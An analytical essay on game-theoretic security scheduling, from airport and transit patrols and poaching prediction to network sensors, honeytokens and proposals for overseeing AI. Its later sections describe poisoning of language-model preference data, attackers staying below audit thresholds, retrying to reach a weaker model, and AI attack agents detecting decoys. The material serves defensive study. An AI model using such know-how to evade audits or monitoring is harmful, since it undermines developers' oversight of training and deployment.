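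Tambe also compares firearm, drug and other violations before ARMOR with those in 2008, 2009 and 2010, but he calls this comparison "not controlled". Passenger numbers, police staffing and the number of people carrying drugs could all have changed over the same period.

### Fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare dodging is easier to study because it happens every day. The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 riders a day when Tambe and colleagues described TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems). Passengers needed a ticket, but no barrier stopped them from boarding without one. An earlier estimate put the cost of fare evasion at $5.6 million a year.

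In the model, riders know the chance of an inspection when they decide whether to pay. If a ticket costs $2 and the fine is $100, a rider who cares only about money will pay if that chance is above 2 per cent. TRUSTS chooses the patrols that bring in the most total revenue from tickets and fines. The officers have to travel on the trains they inspect, so each patrol has to fit the timetable.

The main field trial covered 21 days of patrols and compared computed schedules with baseline schedules that also drew on an expert's judgement. Tambe describes the conditions as identical and lists captures, warnings and violations per 30 minutes of patrol as the measures. He considers the trial a success for the computed schedules.

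This is better evidence than the airport's figures because the two kinds of schedule ran under matched conditions. A general rise in fare dodging would have affected both, so it couldn't easily explain the difference between them.

However, the trial measured how many offenders the officers found, while the model is about persuading riders to pay. Patrols that persuade more riders to pay can catch fewer offenders. Suppose one rider in ten has no ticket, and officers catch ten people for every 100 they check. If riders learn that inspections are frequent and only one in 25 still travels without a ticket, the same officers will catch four in every 100.

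Three weeks of patrols was probably too short for most riders to learn the new odds of being checked. A longer trial could have tracked ticket sales and used separate inspections that didn't follow either schedule to measure the share of passengers without tickets.

The trial also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from game theory. A computed schedule may do well simply because it sends officers to crowded trains at the right times. Comparing it with a rule that sends officers to trains in proportion to passenger numbers would help separate the two effects.

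In another test on Los Angeles trains, TRUSTS and human experts each produced schedules for 90 officers. The computed schedules scored higher overall on 12 security questions. Such scores can reveal obvious gaps in a schedule, but they measure how secure it seems rather than what offenders do.

### Predicting where poachers set snares

Poaching also happens often enough to provide data. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) uses patrol records to predict where rangers will find snares. It divides a park into one-kilometre squares and estimates the risk in each from features such as animal density, habitat, slope, past patrols, and the distance to rivers, roads and villages.

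The patrol records are unreliable because rangers miss snares. When rangers find nothing in a square, it is more likely to be free of snares if they searched it thoroughly than if they walked through it once. PAWS therefore trains several models on data filtered by patrol effort and combines their predictions.

In the first pilot, rangers searched two nine-square-kilometre areas that they had rarely patrolled. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. The predictions could therefore lead rangers to poaching they might otherwise have missed, but with only two areas and no comparison group, the pilot couldn't show that the predictions were better than chance.

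Larger tests followed in Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls national parks in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Tambe reports that they covered 24 areas in each park over six months. The model classed areas as high or low risk, with a medium class in two of the parks, and the rangers didn't know an area's class. They found more snares per square kilometre patrolled in the high-risk areas than in the low-risk ones.

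In these tests, rangers didn't know the predictions, so the predictions couldn't lead them to search high-risk areas harder. Dividing the number of snares by the area patrolled also kept longer patrols from making a place look more dangerous.

The results are good evidence that PAWS can distinguish risky areas from safer ones, but they don't test a Stackelberg defence, because the experiment compared areas rather than ways of scheduling patrols. Tambe describes the poachers in these models as "not fully strategic". If rangers concentrate on the high-risk areas, poachers may move, and the predictions could become less accurate.

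Rangers at Srepok found 521 snares a month with PAWS in 2019, compared with 101 a month in 2018. In March 2021 they found 1,000.

Removing 521 snares is useful whatever the cause, but the increase alone doesn't show that PAWS made the patrols five times as effective. The rangers would have found the same number if there were 1,010 snares in the sanctuary each month and their success rate rose from 10 to 52 per cent, or if they always found 10 per cent and the number of snares rose from 1,010 to 5,210. More hours on patrol could also explain part of the increase. The blind tests make it plausible that the predictions helped, but they don't show by how much.

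### The claim of $100 million in savings

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. They cite two papers by analysts at CREATE, a USC research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security. CREATE helped fund and develop ARMOR and PROTECT, so the two papers aren't independent evaluations.

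*Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), by von Winterfeldt, Farrow and colleagues, estimates a median net benefit of about $385 million for ten research products, with a range from $54 million to $877 million. Most of the ten are unrelated to security games. A breakdown in Maya's *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (2019) attributes $256 million to a model that predicts coastal flooding. ARMOR and PROTECT, which are based on security games, together account for about $64 million.

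The total net benefit of security games exceeds $100 million only if IRIS, the system for air marshals, is included. The table gives the median net benefits reported by von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*.

| System | Median net benefit | Main source of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | $29.0 million | Fewer patrol teams |
| PROTECT | $35.5 million | Lower estimated vulnerability to attack |
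| IRIS | $529.8 million | Probably the estimated value of better security on flights |

Only the ARMOR figure consists mainly of reduced spending. Maya's calculation assumes that the airport needed four patrol teams before ARMOR and two afterwards. With a quarter of the work paid at overtime rates, this saves about $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year. Over ten years, these benefits come to $31.8 million, or $30.7 million after costs. The median of $29.0 million comes from simulations that vary the inputs.

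(The entry for drugs appears to contain a mistake. It lists 15 extra seizures a year at $1,000 each, which should be worth $15,000, but counts them as $130,000. Correcting this would reduce the ten-year total by only about $1.2 million.)

About 95 per cent of ARMOR's benefit therefore depends on halving the number of teams without making the airport less secure. Maya's sensitivity analysis varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of each seizure, but not the number of teams. If the airport could have managed with three teams and a simple random roster, ARMOR's staffing benefit would be half as large.

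The PROTECT figure is an estimate of reduced risk. To estimate the value of better ferry patrols in New York, the analysts used worldwide data for the chance of an attack, and models and expert judgement for its chance of success. They used past attacks and passenger numbers to estimate the damage. This is the same kind of calculation as the risk formula criticised earlier, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody knows the true probability of an attack.

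Maya's calculation for PROTECT also covers six past years and four future ones, while Tambe says the system was used from 2011 to 2017. If its use ended in 2017, the benefits expected for later years probably never occurred. Those benefits would be worth roughly $14 million if the total were spread evenly over the ten years.

For IRIS, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020) estimates the value of relative improvements in security without knowing the absolute level. It relies on "the rationality assumption", which probably means assuming that the government's existing spending on air marshals was worth about what it cost. Under that assumption, a percentage improvement in a large programme has a large value.

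CREATE's 25 studies found that benefits exceeded costs in every case, but the cases were not a random sample of research projects. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the benefits is the hardest part, and that an analyst has to know how well the agency was performing before the new system was introduced.

The claim that security games saved $100 million is therefore misleading. Their benefits may have been worth that much, but the evidence supports financial savings closer to $30 million, and most of that depends on one assumption about staffing at one airport.

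### What auditors found at the air marshal service

The large estimate for IRIS depends on the value of the air marshal programme itself, which auditors have questioned. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service considered its travel budget and number of marshals, but not risk, when it first divided its resources between domestic and international flights. The service aimed to cover as many flights as possible.

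A scheduling program can't correct a poor division of guard time made before it runs. Suppose the defender in the four-target game decides in advance to spend half the guard's time on A and B and half on C and D. Half is too little for A and B, so even her best schedule, which guards A 43.75 per cent of the time and B 6.25 per cent, lets the attacker expect 5.63 from attacking either. The attacker would expect 3.87 if she could divide the time freely.

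The service also revised its domestic strategy in 2014 by consulting 30 experts, but it did not collect their views systematically or assign numerical values to the risks. Officials replied that this was appropriate because they were updating a strategy, not conducting a study. They also had not recorded why they chose particular international destinations, because they had seen no need to.

GAO also criticised how the service measured its own performance. A single coverage score combined 11 categories, so good results in one could hide poor results in another. Officials said they hadn't given their leaders all the separate results because nobody had asked for them.

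The Department of Homeland Security agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations. The service began recording its reasons for choosing destinations in the summer of 2016 and later reported all 11 scores. It didn't carry out the recommendation to consider risk when dividing resources between domestic and international flights, and GAO eventually closed that recommendation as not implemented.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had no information on whether its air marshals deter attacks, even though officials called deterrence one of the marshals' main contributions. The marshal programme cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. The TSA also had no data on the deterrent effect of its other measures, including airport dog teams.

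Officials answered that deterrence is difficult to measure. GAO pointed out that federal law requires agencies to assess their programmes, and that methods for studying deterrence exist. The department agreed to try. From 2018 to 2021, the TSA studied how attackers might change their plans in response to the visibility, frequency and predictability of security measures, including air marshals.

GAO closed that recommendation as implemented, and officials said the studies had informed their decisions. GAO's account gives no estimate of how many attacks the marshals deter, so the value of IRIS remains very uncertain. Even a large improvement in scheduling is worth little if marshals rarely affect an attacker's choice.

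### When patrols don't follow the schedule

A computed defence works as planned only if people carry it out. Randomly missed shifts raise the defender's loss, and regular exceptions are worse. If a supervisor in the four-target game always moved the guard away from A on Fridays, an attacker who noticed could strike A on a Friday and take 10.

Train patrols are especially easy to disrupt. An officer who stops to deal with a passenger may miss the next train and then be unable to follow the rest of the schedule. If each of ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of a delay, the officer has a 60 per cent chance of completing the patrol on time.

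Tambe's group dealt with delays by modelling patrols as Markov decision processes, in which each action can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. The solution gives the officer an action for each place and time, so a delay doesn't make the rest of the plan useless. The action may still be chosen at random at each step, which keeps the patrol unpredictable.

Air marshals' schedules also changed in practice. The journalist Kylie Bielby reports that the department responded to a GAO review by promising to track marshals' actual hours against their scheduled ones and to give supervisors guidance on who could change a schedule and how. The review concerned working conditions rather than randomisation, but without records of actual hours it is hard to know whether marshals are covering flights with the intended probabilities.

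Some overrides are sensible, because an officer may know about a road closure or a new threat that isn't in the program's inputs. Tambe lists the need for human supervision among the lessons of the deployments. The agency can use what the officer knows by changing the inputs and drawing a new schedule. If staff instead replace the assignments they dislike, the odds of each assignment may end up far from the computed ones.

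A system can also fail because an agency never adopts it. Tambe's group presented its work on Mumbai's checkpoints at India's national police academy in 2016. Tambe says the researchers hadn't spent enough time with the police to build trust. At the Los Angeles airport, by contrast, they worked closely with the police throughout.

### Which systems are still in use?

Reports of ARMOR's use end in 2017. Maya dates the original program from 2008 to 2013, leaving out its first months, and a successor called AVATA from 2014 to 2017. The reported dates for PROTECT also end in 2017. In 2026, Kim and colleagues mentioned the airport, Coast Guard and air marshal deployments but didn't say that any of them was still running.

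It is less clear whether the air marshal service still uses IRIS. In March 2018 the service began to give priority to flights with passengers who matched the TSA's intelligence-based screening rules, and in November 2020 officials told GAO that they were planning further changes. GAO's account doesn't name IRIS, so the service could have kept it, changed the values it used, or dropped it. The service continues to operate, and GAO reported that its budget was $735 million in fiscal year 2023.

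PAWS has the most recent evidence of use. By 2022, Tambe's group was making it available through SMART, a platform for managing ranger patrols, and aimed to reach 800 national parks. He lists sites it had reached in seven countries, including Srepok in Cambodia and Royal Belum in Malaysia. The list does not show how often rangers at each site followed its advice or whether poaching fell.

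## How far does the model fit computer networks and AI systems?

A network defender may have thousands of machines, accounts and files to protect, but only enough analysts and monitoring tools to watch some of them closely. Security games were built for this kind of shortage, but most of the model's assumptions come from guarding physical places.

Some software defences aren't scarce. If a patch fixes a flaw on one machine, the defender can usually install it on all the others with little extra effort, so she has no reason to randomise. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) makes a similar distinction between decoys, which make an attack less attractive, and a block on outgoing traffic, which removes data theft as a possible outcome. Security games are more useful for allocating sensors, analysts' time and audits, which are limited.

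### Four assumptions in software

Unlike an airport's defender, who knows how many terminals there are, a network's defender may not know all her targets. She will not guard an access credential, for example, if she does not know that it is exposed. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 search of public code repositories that found 1,681 working credentials, which opened the systems of 723 organisations.

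The attacker's payoffs are hard to guess too. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes an automated thief that took 53 sets of fake credentials for Amazon's cloud service and tried to use them on the cheapest generative AI model Amazon sells. A defender who valued each key by the data behind it would have misjudged the thief's goal.

The model's assumption that the attacker strikes only once fits computer networks and AI systems worst. *Game Petri Nets* lists several ways one break-in helps with the next: stolen passwords may work elsewhere, hidden programs stay behind, and the intruder keeps what he learned about the network. In July 2026, an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, involved about 17,600 automated actions over four and a half days.

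Surveillance can be much faster than the model assumes. An attacker in the four-target game needs about 365 observations to estimate how often the guard is at A to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. At one observation a day, that takes a year. If a network's defences made a new draw every minute and the attacker could see each result afterwards, it would take about six hours.

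This makes it more plausible that the attacker knows the odds. But if the defender redraws the sensor locations only once a month, he may have time to find that month's sensors, and then randomizing no longer protects her.

### Placing sensors in a network

Lin and colleagues, whose two-route example appeared earlier, calculate how much an attacker gains from knowing about the sensors. Their network is a physical site where an intruder moves along corridors past wireless sensors. An intruder who moves from one computer to another also follows a route, so the same structure applies, with some reservations.

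For each link in the network, the defender decides whether to install a sensor, which type to use, and whether to process its readings on the spot or on a shared server. Each link can have only one sensor, and her choices must respect three limits:

- The total cost can't exceed her budget.
- The load on the server can't exceed its capacity.
- The chance that at least one sensor raises a false alarm can't exceed a fixed level.

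The attacker chooses which targets to attack and one route to each, or stays away. If the sensor on link e detects an intruder with probability p_e, he gets through a route undetected with probability

q = Π_e (1 − p_e)

where the product covers the links on that route. In the experiments, the three types of sensor detect about 30, 58 and 76 per cent of intruders. A route past one sensor of each of the two better types lets him through 0.42 × 0.24, or about 10 per cent, of the time.

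The best sensor has a false alarm probability of 0.55 per cent, but with 100 of them the chance of at least one false alarm is 42 per cent. An extra sensor can therefore do harm, unlike an extra guard in the basic model, which never does any.

As in the basic model, randomising where the sensors go can help the defender only if the attacker learns the probabilities but not the placement chosen. If he sees the placement before he moves, he responds to it as he would if it were permanent. Her payoff is then an average of the payoffs from the fixed placements, which can't be higher than the best of them.

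In the two-route example, if the attacker gets through, he gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If the sensor catches him, he loses 1 and the defender gains 1. The routes lead to different targets, and he can attack both.

| Defence | What the attacker does | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor always on the same route | Takes the other route | −1 |
| Coin toss, result hidden | Takes both, and the sensor catches him on one | 0 |
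| Coin toss, result visible | Takes the route without the sensor | −1 |

If her payoff is always −λ times his, every point that randomising takes from him is worth λ to her.

Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's calculation harder. When he can see the sensors, he can give each link a length of −ln(1 − p_e), which turns the product of his chances of evading detection into a sum, and then find the safest route with a standard shortest-path algorithm. When he knows only the odds, finding the best route is NP-hard, as it was on Mumbai's roads. This gives the defender little protection on a small network. Where Lin and colleagues could check every route, their route search found an optimal one for the attacker in 992 of 1,000 tests.

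The defender's problem is NP-hard in either case. For fixed placements, the paper offers a heuristic called RADAR. It starts with the strongest sensor on every link, which usually exceeds the limits. It then downgrades or removes sensors where this reduces the excess most for the least loss, and finally tries upgrades and swaps. The table shows the results of 3,500 tests, with each shortfall given as a percentage of the range of possible payoffs.

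| Method | Found the best placement | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every placement | 100% | 0 | 0 | 19 milliseconds |
| RADAR | 47% | 3.6% | 48% | 0.33 milliseconds |
| RADAR without upgrades and swaps | 23% | 8.7% | 75% | 0.19 milliseconds |
| Adding one sensor at a time | 14% | 43% | 78% | 0.03 milliseconds |

Adding one sensor at a time probably does badly because a single sensor achieves little if the intruder can go round it. RADAR performs well on average, but its worst case is poor enough that a defender with a small network should check every placement instead.

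Lin and colleagues compute randomised defences by building up short lists of placements and attacks, much as the double oracle method does, but they search for the best responses heuristically. In 500 Stackelberg games small enough to solve exactly, the defender's payoff differed from the exact payoff by 0.43 per cent of the range on average, and by 4.3 per cent at most.

The exact comparisons cover networks of at most eight points, and the largest tests used ten, so the results are weak evidence about a network with thousands of machines. The links in the model are also fixed, but in a computer network, an intruder who steals an administrator's password may open a route that wasn't on the defender's map.

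### Moving target defence

Moving target defence is one way to keep the draw hidden. It repeatedly changes which parts of a system get protection, or how the system is set up, before an intruder can work out the current draw.

*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models this defence as a repeated security game. In each round, the defender protects one target, chosen with probabilities that depend on what both players did in the previous round. With four targets, the previous round has 16 possible outcomes, so the defender must set 64 probabilities. With 100 targets, the defender must set a million. The optimization problem for finding the best Stackelberg strategy has binary variables and local optima, so it soon becomes impractical to solve as the number of targets grows.

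Their cheaper alternative comes from research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A zero-determinant strategy forces the players' long-run average payoffs, U_d and U_a, to satisfy

α U_d + β U_a + γ = 0

whatever the attacker does. If the defender can choose α, β and γ so that her payoff rises with his, an attacker who does his best for himself also does his best for her. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a strategy can match the Stackelberg payoff under certain conditions, and they give a second program for when it can't. The payoffs don't include the cost of switching, which on a real network could mean interrupted service.

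### Fake credentials that an intruder can test

Decoys protect a network differently, because the defender wants the intruder to attack them. A honeypot is a decoy computer system, and a honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password or access key. Legitimate users have no reason to use either, so any use is a strong sign of an intruder.

The intruder may try to spot the decoys before attacking. *Deception by Design* (2015) modelled attackers who can detect honeypots and found that the defender then needs greater capabilities to get the same result. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) covers several similar games, in which the defender can disguise honeypots as real systems or vice versa. Gans asks how the best share of fake keys changes when the intruder can test a key at a price.

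Suppose an intruder gains 10 from using a genuine key and loses 10 if he is caught using a fake. If he can't test the keys, he will use one as long as no more than half of them are fake. A defender who badly wants to catch him therefore makes exactly half of them fake.

Suppose the attacker can buy a perfect test that sets off no alarm. If half the keys are fake, the test saves him an average of 5 per key. It is worth less at any other mix, because with fewer fakes he needs it less, and with more he rarely finds a key worth using. The mix that leaves him just willing to use an untested key therefore also gives him the most reason to test. Gans proves that this holds for every informative private test, including imperfect ones.

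The effect on the defender depends on the price of the test. Suppose she has 70 genuine keys and 100 fakes, each found by a different intruder, and the benefit to her of catching an intruder is three times the harm of losing a key. She can sort the keys into groups that intruders can tell apart, for example by where she stores them, without revealing which keys in a group are fake.

- If a test costs more than 5, she puts 70 fakes with the 70 genuine keys and sets the other 30 apart, where intruders ignore them. She loses 70 keys and catches 70 intruders.
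- If a test costs 3, she can put only 30 fakes with the genuine keys, because with any more the intruders would start testing. She still loses 70 keys but catches only 30 intruders.
- If a test costs 1, mixing in so few fakes that nobody tests would catch too few intruders to cover her losses. She does better to surround some of the genuine keys with nine fakes each. Paying 1 for a one-in-ten chance of a key worth 10 gains an intruder nothing, so he leaves that group alone.

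In the example where a test costs 3, nobody tests a key, but the possibility of testing cuts the number of alarms from 70 to 30 while thefts stay the same. A manager would be wrong to take the drop in alarms as a sign of fewer break-ins. Gans draws the same conclusion about alerts in general.

The effort intruders need to test real decoys varies. Gans cites researchers who identified 7,605 decoy systems across the internet in 2018. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a skilled attacker will recognise a fake credential made from a generic template, and people can tune automated scanners to flag credentials whose naming patterns or randomness differ from those of an organisation's real ones.

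The defender can also make testing take more work. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) plants fake flaws in program code to distract AI agents that search it for real ones. Each fake looks exploitable but depends on a condition that never holds, and the agent has to do a lot of work to discover this. In tests on 70 pieces of software, the effect grew as the number of fakes rose from one to five. Harmless extra code had much less effect, because the agents read it without finding anything to check.

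Decoys remain optional for most organisations. Zeltser (2026) writes in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* that he hasn't seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys.

### Three proposals for overseeing AI

People who check AI systems also have too little time to check everything. Kim and colleagues propose three security games for deciding what to check and which models to use, but they don't test any of the games.

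| Proposal | Targets | Resources | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing training feedback | Items of feedback, or the people who supply them | Human checks and weaker language models | How far corrupted feedback would push the model from its intended behaviour |
| Allocating evaluators | Areas of use, such as coding, medicine and law | Human experts, weaker language models and teams of AI agents | The expected harm from failures that evaluators miss |
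| Assigning models to tasks | Tasks, such as writing code or handling sensitive data | The limited capacity of each model | The harm if a model fails or a malicious prompt succeeds |

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Some of those people may deliberately submit false judgements. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of these judgements can noticeably change a model's output. They argue that a fixed filter encourages attackers to stay just below its threshold, so the defender should commit to a randomised plan for rechecking the data.

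An attack of this kind consists of many small strikes. Suppose an attacker corrupts 100 of 10,000 judgements, and the developer rechecks 500 at random. If a check always reveals a false judgement, she has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing all of them. If one person supplied all 100, she can throw out that person's work, but if 100 people supplied one each, she removes only about five.

Kim and colleagues list collusion as one of the difficulties. The developer also has to estimate how much damage each item would do, using noisy data that changes over time, and account for attackers who can see only part of the auditing plan.

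They defend the Stackelberg assumption as cautious, because a plan that works when attackers know part of it should also work when they know less. That is likely but not certain. In the earlier game with two pairs of targets, if the attacker can't see the defence and plays his Nash strategy, the Stackelberg defence gives the defender −2.5, when she could have had −2.

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide how much to test it in each area. Coding errors may be common but minor, while medical errors may be rarer and far more harmful. Solving the game would give the share of evaluators to assign to each area. The evaluators would then look for failures there by the usual methods, such as trying to provoke harmful answers.

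The adversary here can be a real attacker or uncertainty about where the model fails. The two call for different defences, as the lightning example showed. An accidental failure in medicine doesn't move to law when evaluators check medicine. Treating every failure as an adversary could therefore leave too few evaluators on the areas where accidents do most of the damage.

The paper lists several other problems. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average errors. There is no common way to describe the mistakes that people, weaker models and automated tests make. Many tasks combine several steps, so it isn't clear what should count as one target. Records of past attacks are limited, and the models and attackers keep changing.

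A company with several AI models can't afford to use the most reliable one for everything. In the proposed game, the company assigns its better models to some tasks more often than others, because it expects attackers to target the least protected tasks.

Randomising is a weak defence here if attackers can try again. Suppose the strong model handles a task 61 per cent of the time, the same share as the guard spends at A. An attacker who needs the weak model has about a 91 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in five tries. The company would have to penalise failed attempts, for instance by blocking the account.

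Kim and colleagues concede that a single-stage game may not be enough, and that assignments have to happen in real time. The company would also have to learn each model's risks while using it. The range of tasks is open-ended, and some failures are subtle, appear late, or arise only when models interact.

### Do automated attackers know more?

In 2025, researchers found that published defences for language models did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. This finding supports planning for an attacker who knows the defence. Cheap automation could make such attackers more common, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

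Automated attacks are cheap. Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, measured what attackers would pay for AI models per objective reached and found an average of $1.33 without decoys and $31.10 with them. In one of its tests, a deceptive defence delayed the first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the attacking agent still reached it in all ten runs. At these costs, an attacker can afford to probe a defence many times before choosing where to strike.

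An attacker who can learn about a defence may not do so. In *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the security company Horizon3.ai compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human testers. According to the company's summary, the models fell for deception more often than the people did. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the human testers were deceived about 37 per cent of the time. Individual decisions in a test may not predict how the same models would behave over a long attack on a live network.

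The thief who stole the 53 fake credentials didn't run Gans's silent test either. He tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft, which set off the alarm.

Automated attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) found that the effect of decoys on AI attackers changes sharply once the attackers know the signs of a honeypot. It is also uncertain how much decoys help. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare them with a control that has the same hardening but no decoys. Without such a control, it is hard to tell whether an attack failed because of the decoys or because the defender had removed a real weakness.

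Assuming a fully informed attacker is reasonable for any part of a defence that he can probe safely. The assumption is less realistic for decoys that he can't test without setting off an alarm, at least while many automated attackers don't look for them. Relying on that ignorance is risky, because one attacker who learns to recognise the decoys can tell others how.

Decoys might also deter attacks. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which Gans argues that the possible existence of honeytokens will make AI agents more cautious "if they fear getting caught". An agent that readily takes the bait shows little of that caution. The paper models the deterrent effect as a higher perceived chance of detection, which it treats as a known constant.

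Automation may change the attacker's payoffs more than it changes what he knows. A terrorist who gets caught loses his freedom or his life, while an automated attacker may lose only an account and a few dollars. If an attacker gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 10 when caught, the defender can reduce his expected gain to zero by covering the target half the time. If he loses nothing when caught, she has to cover it all the time.
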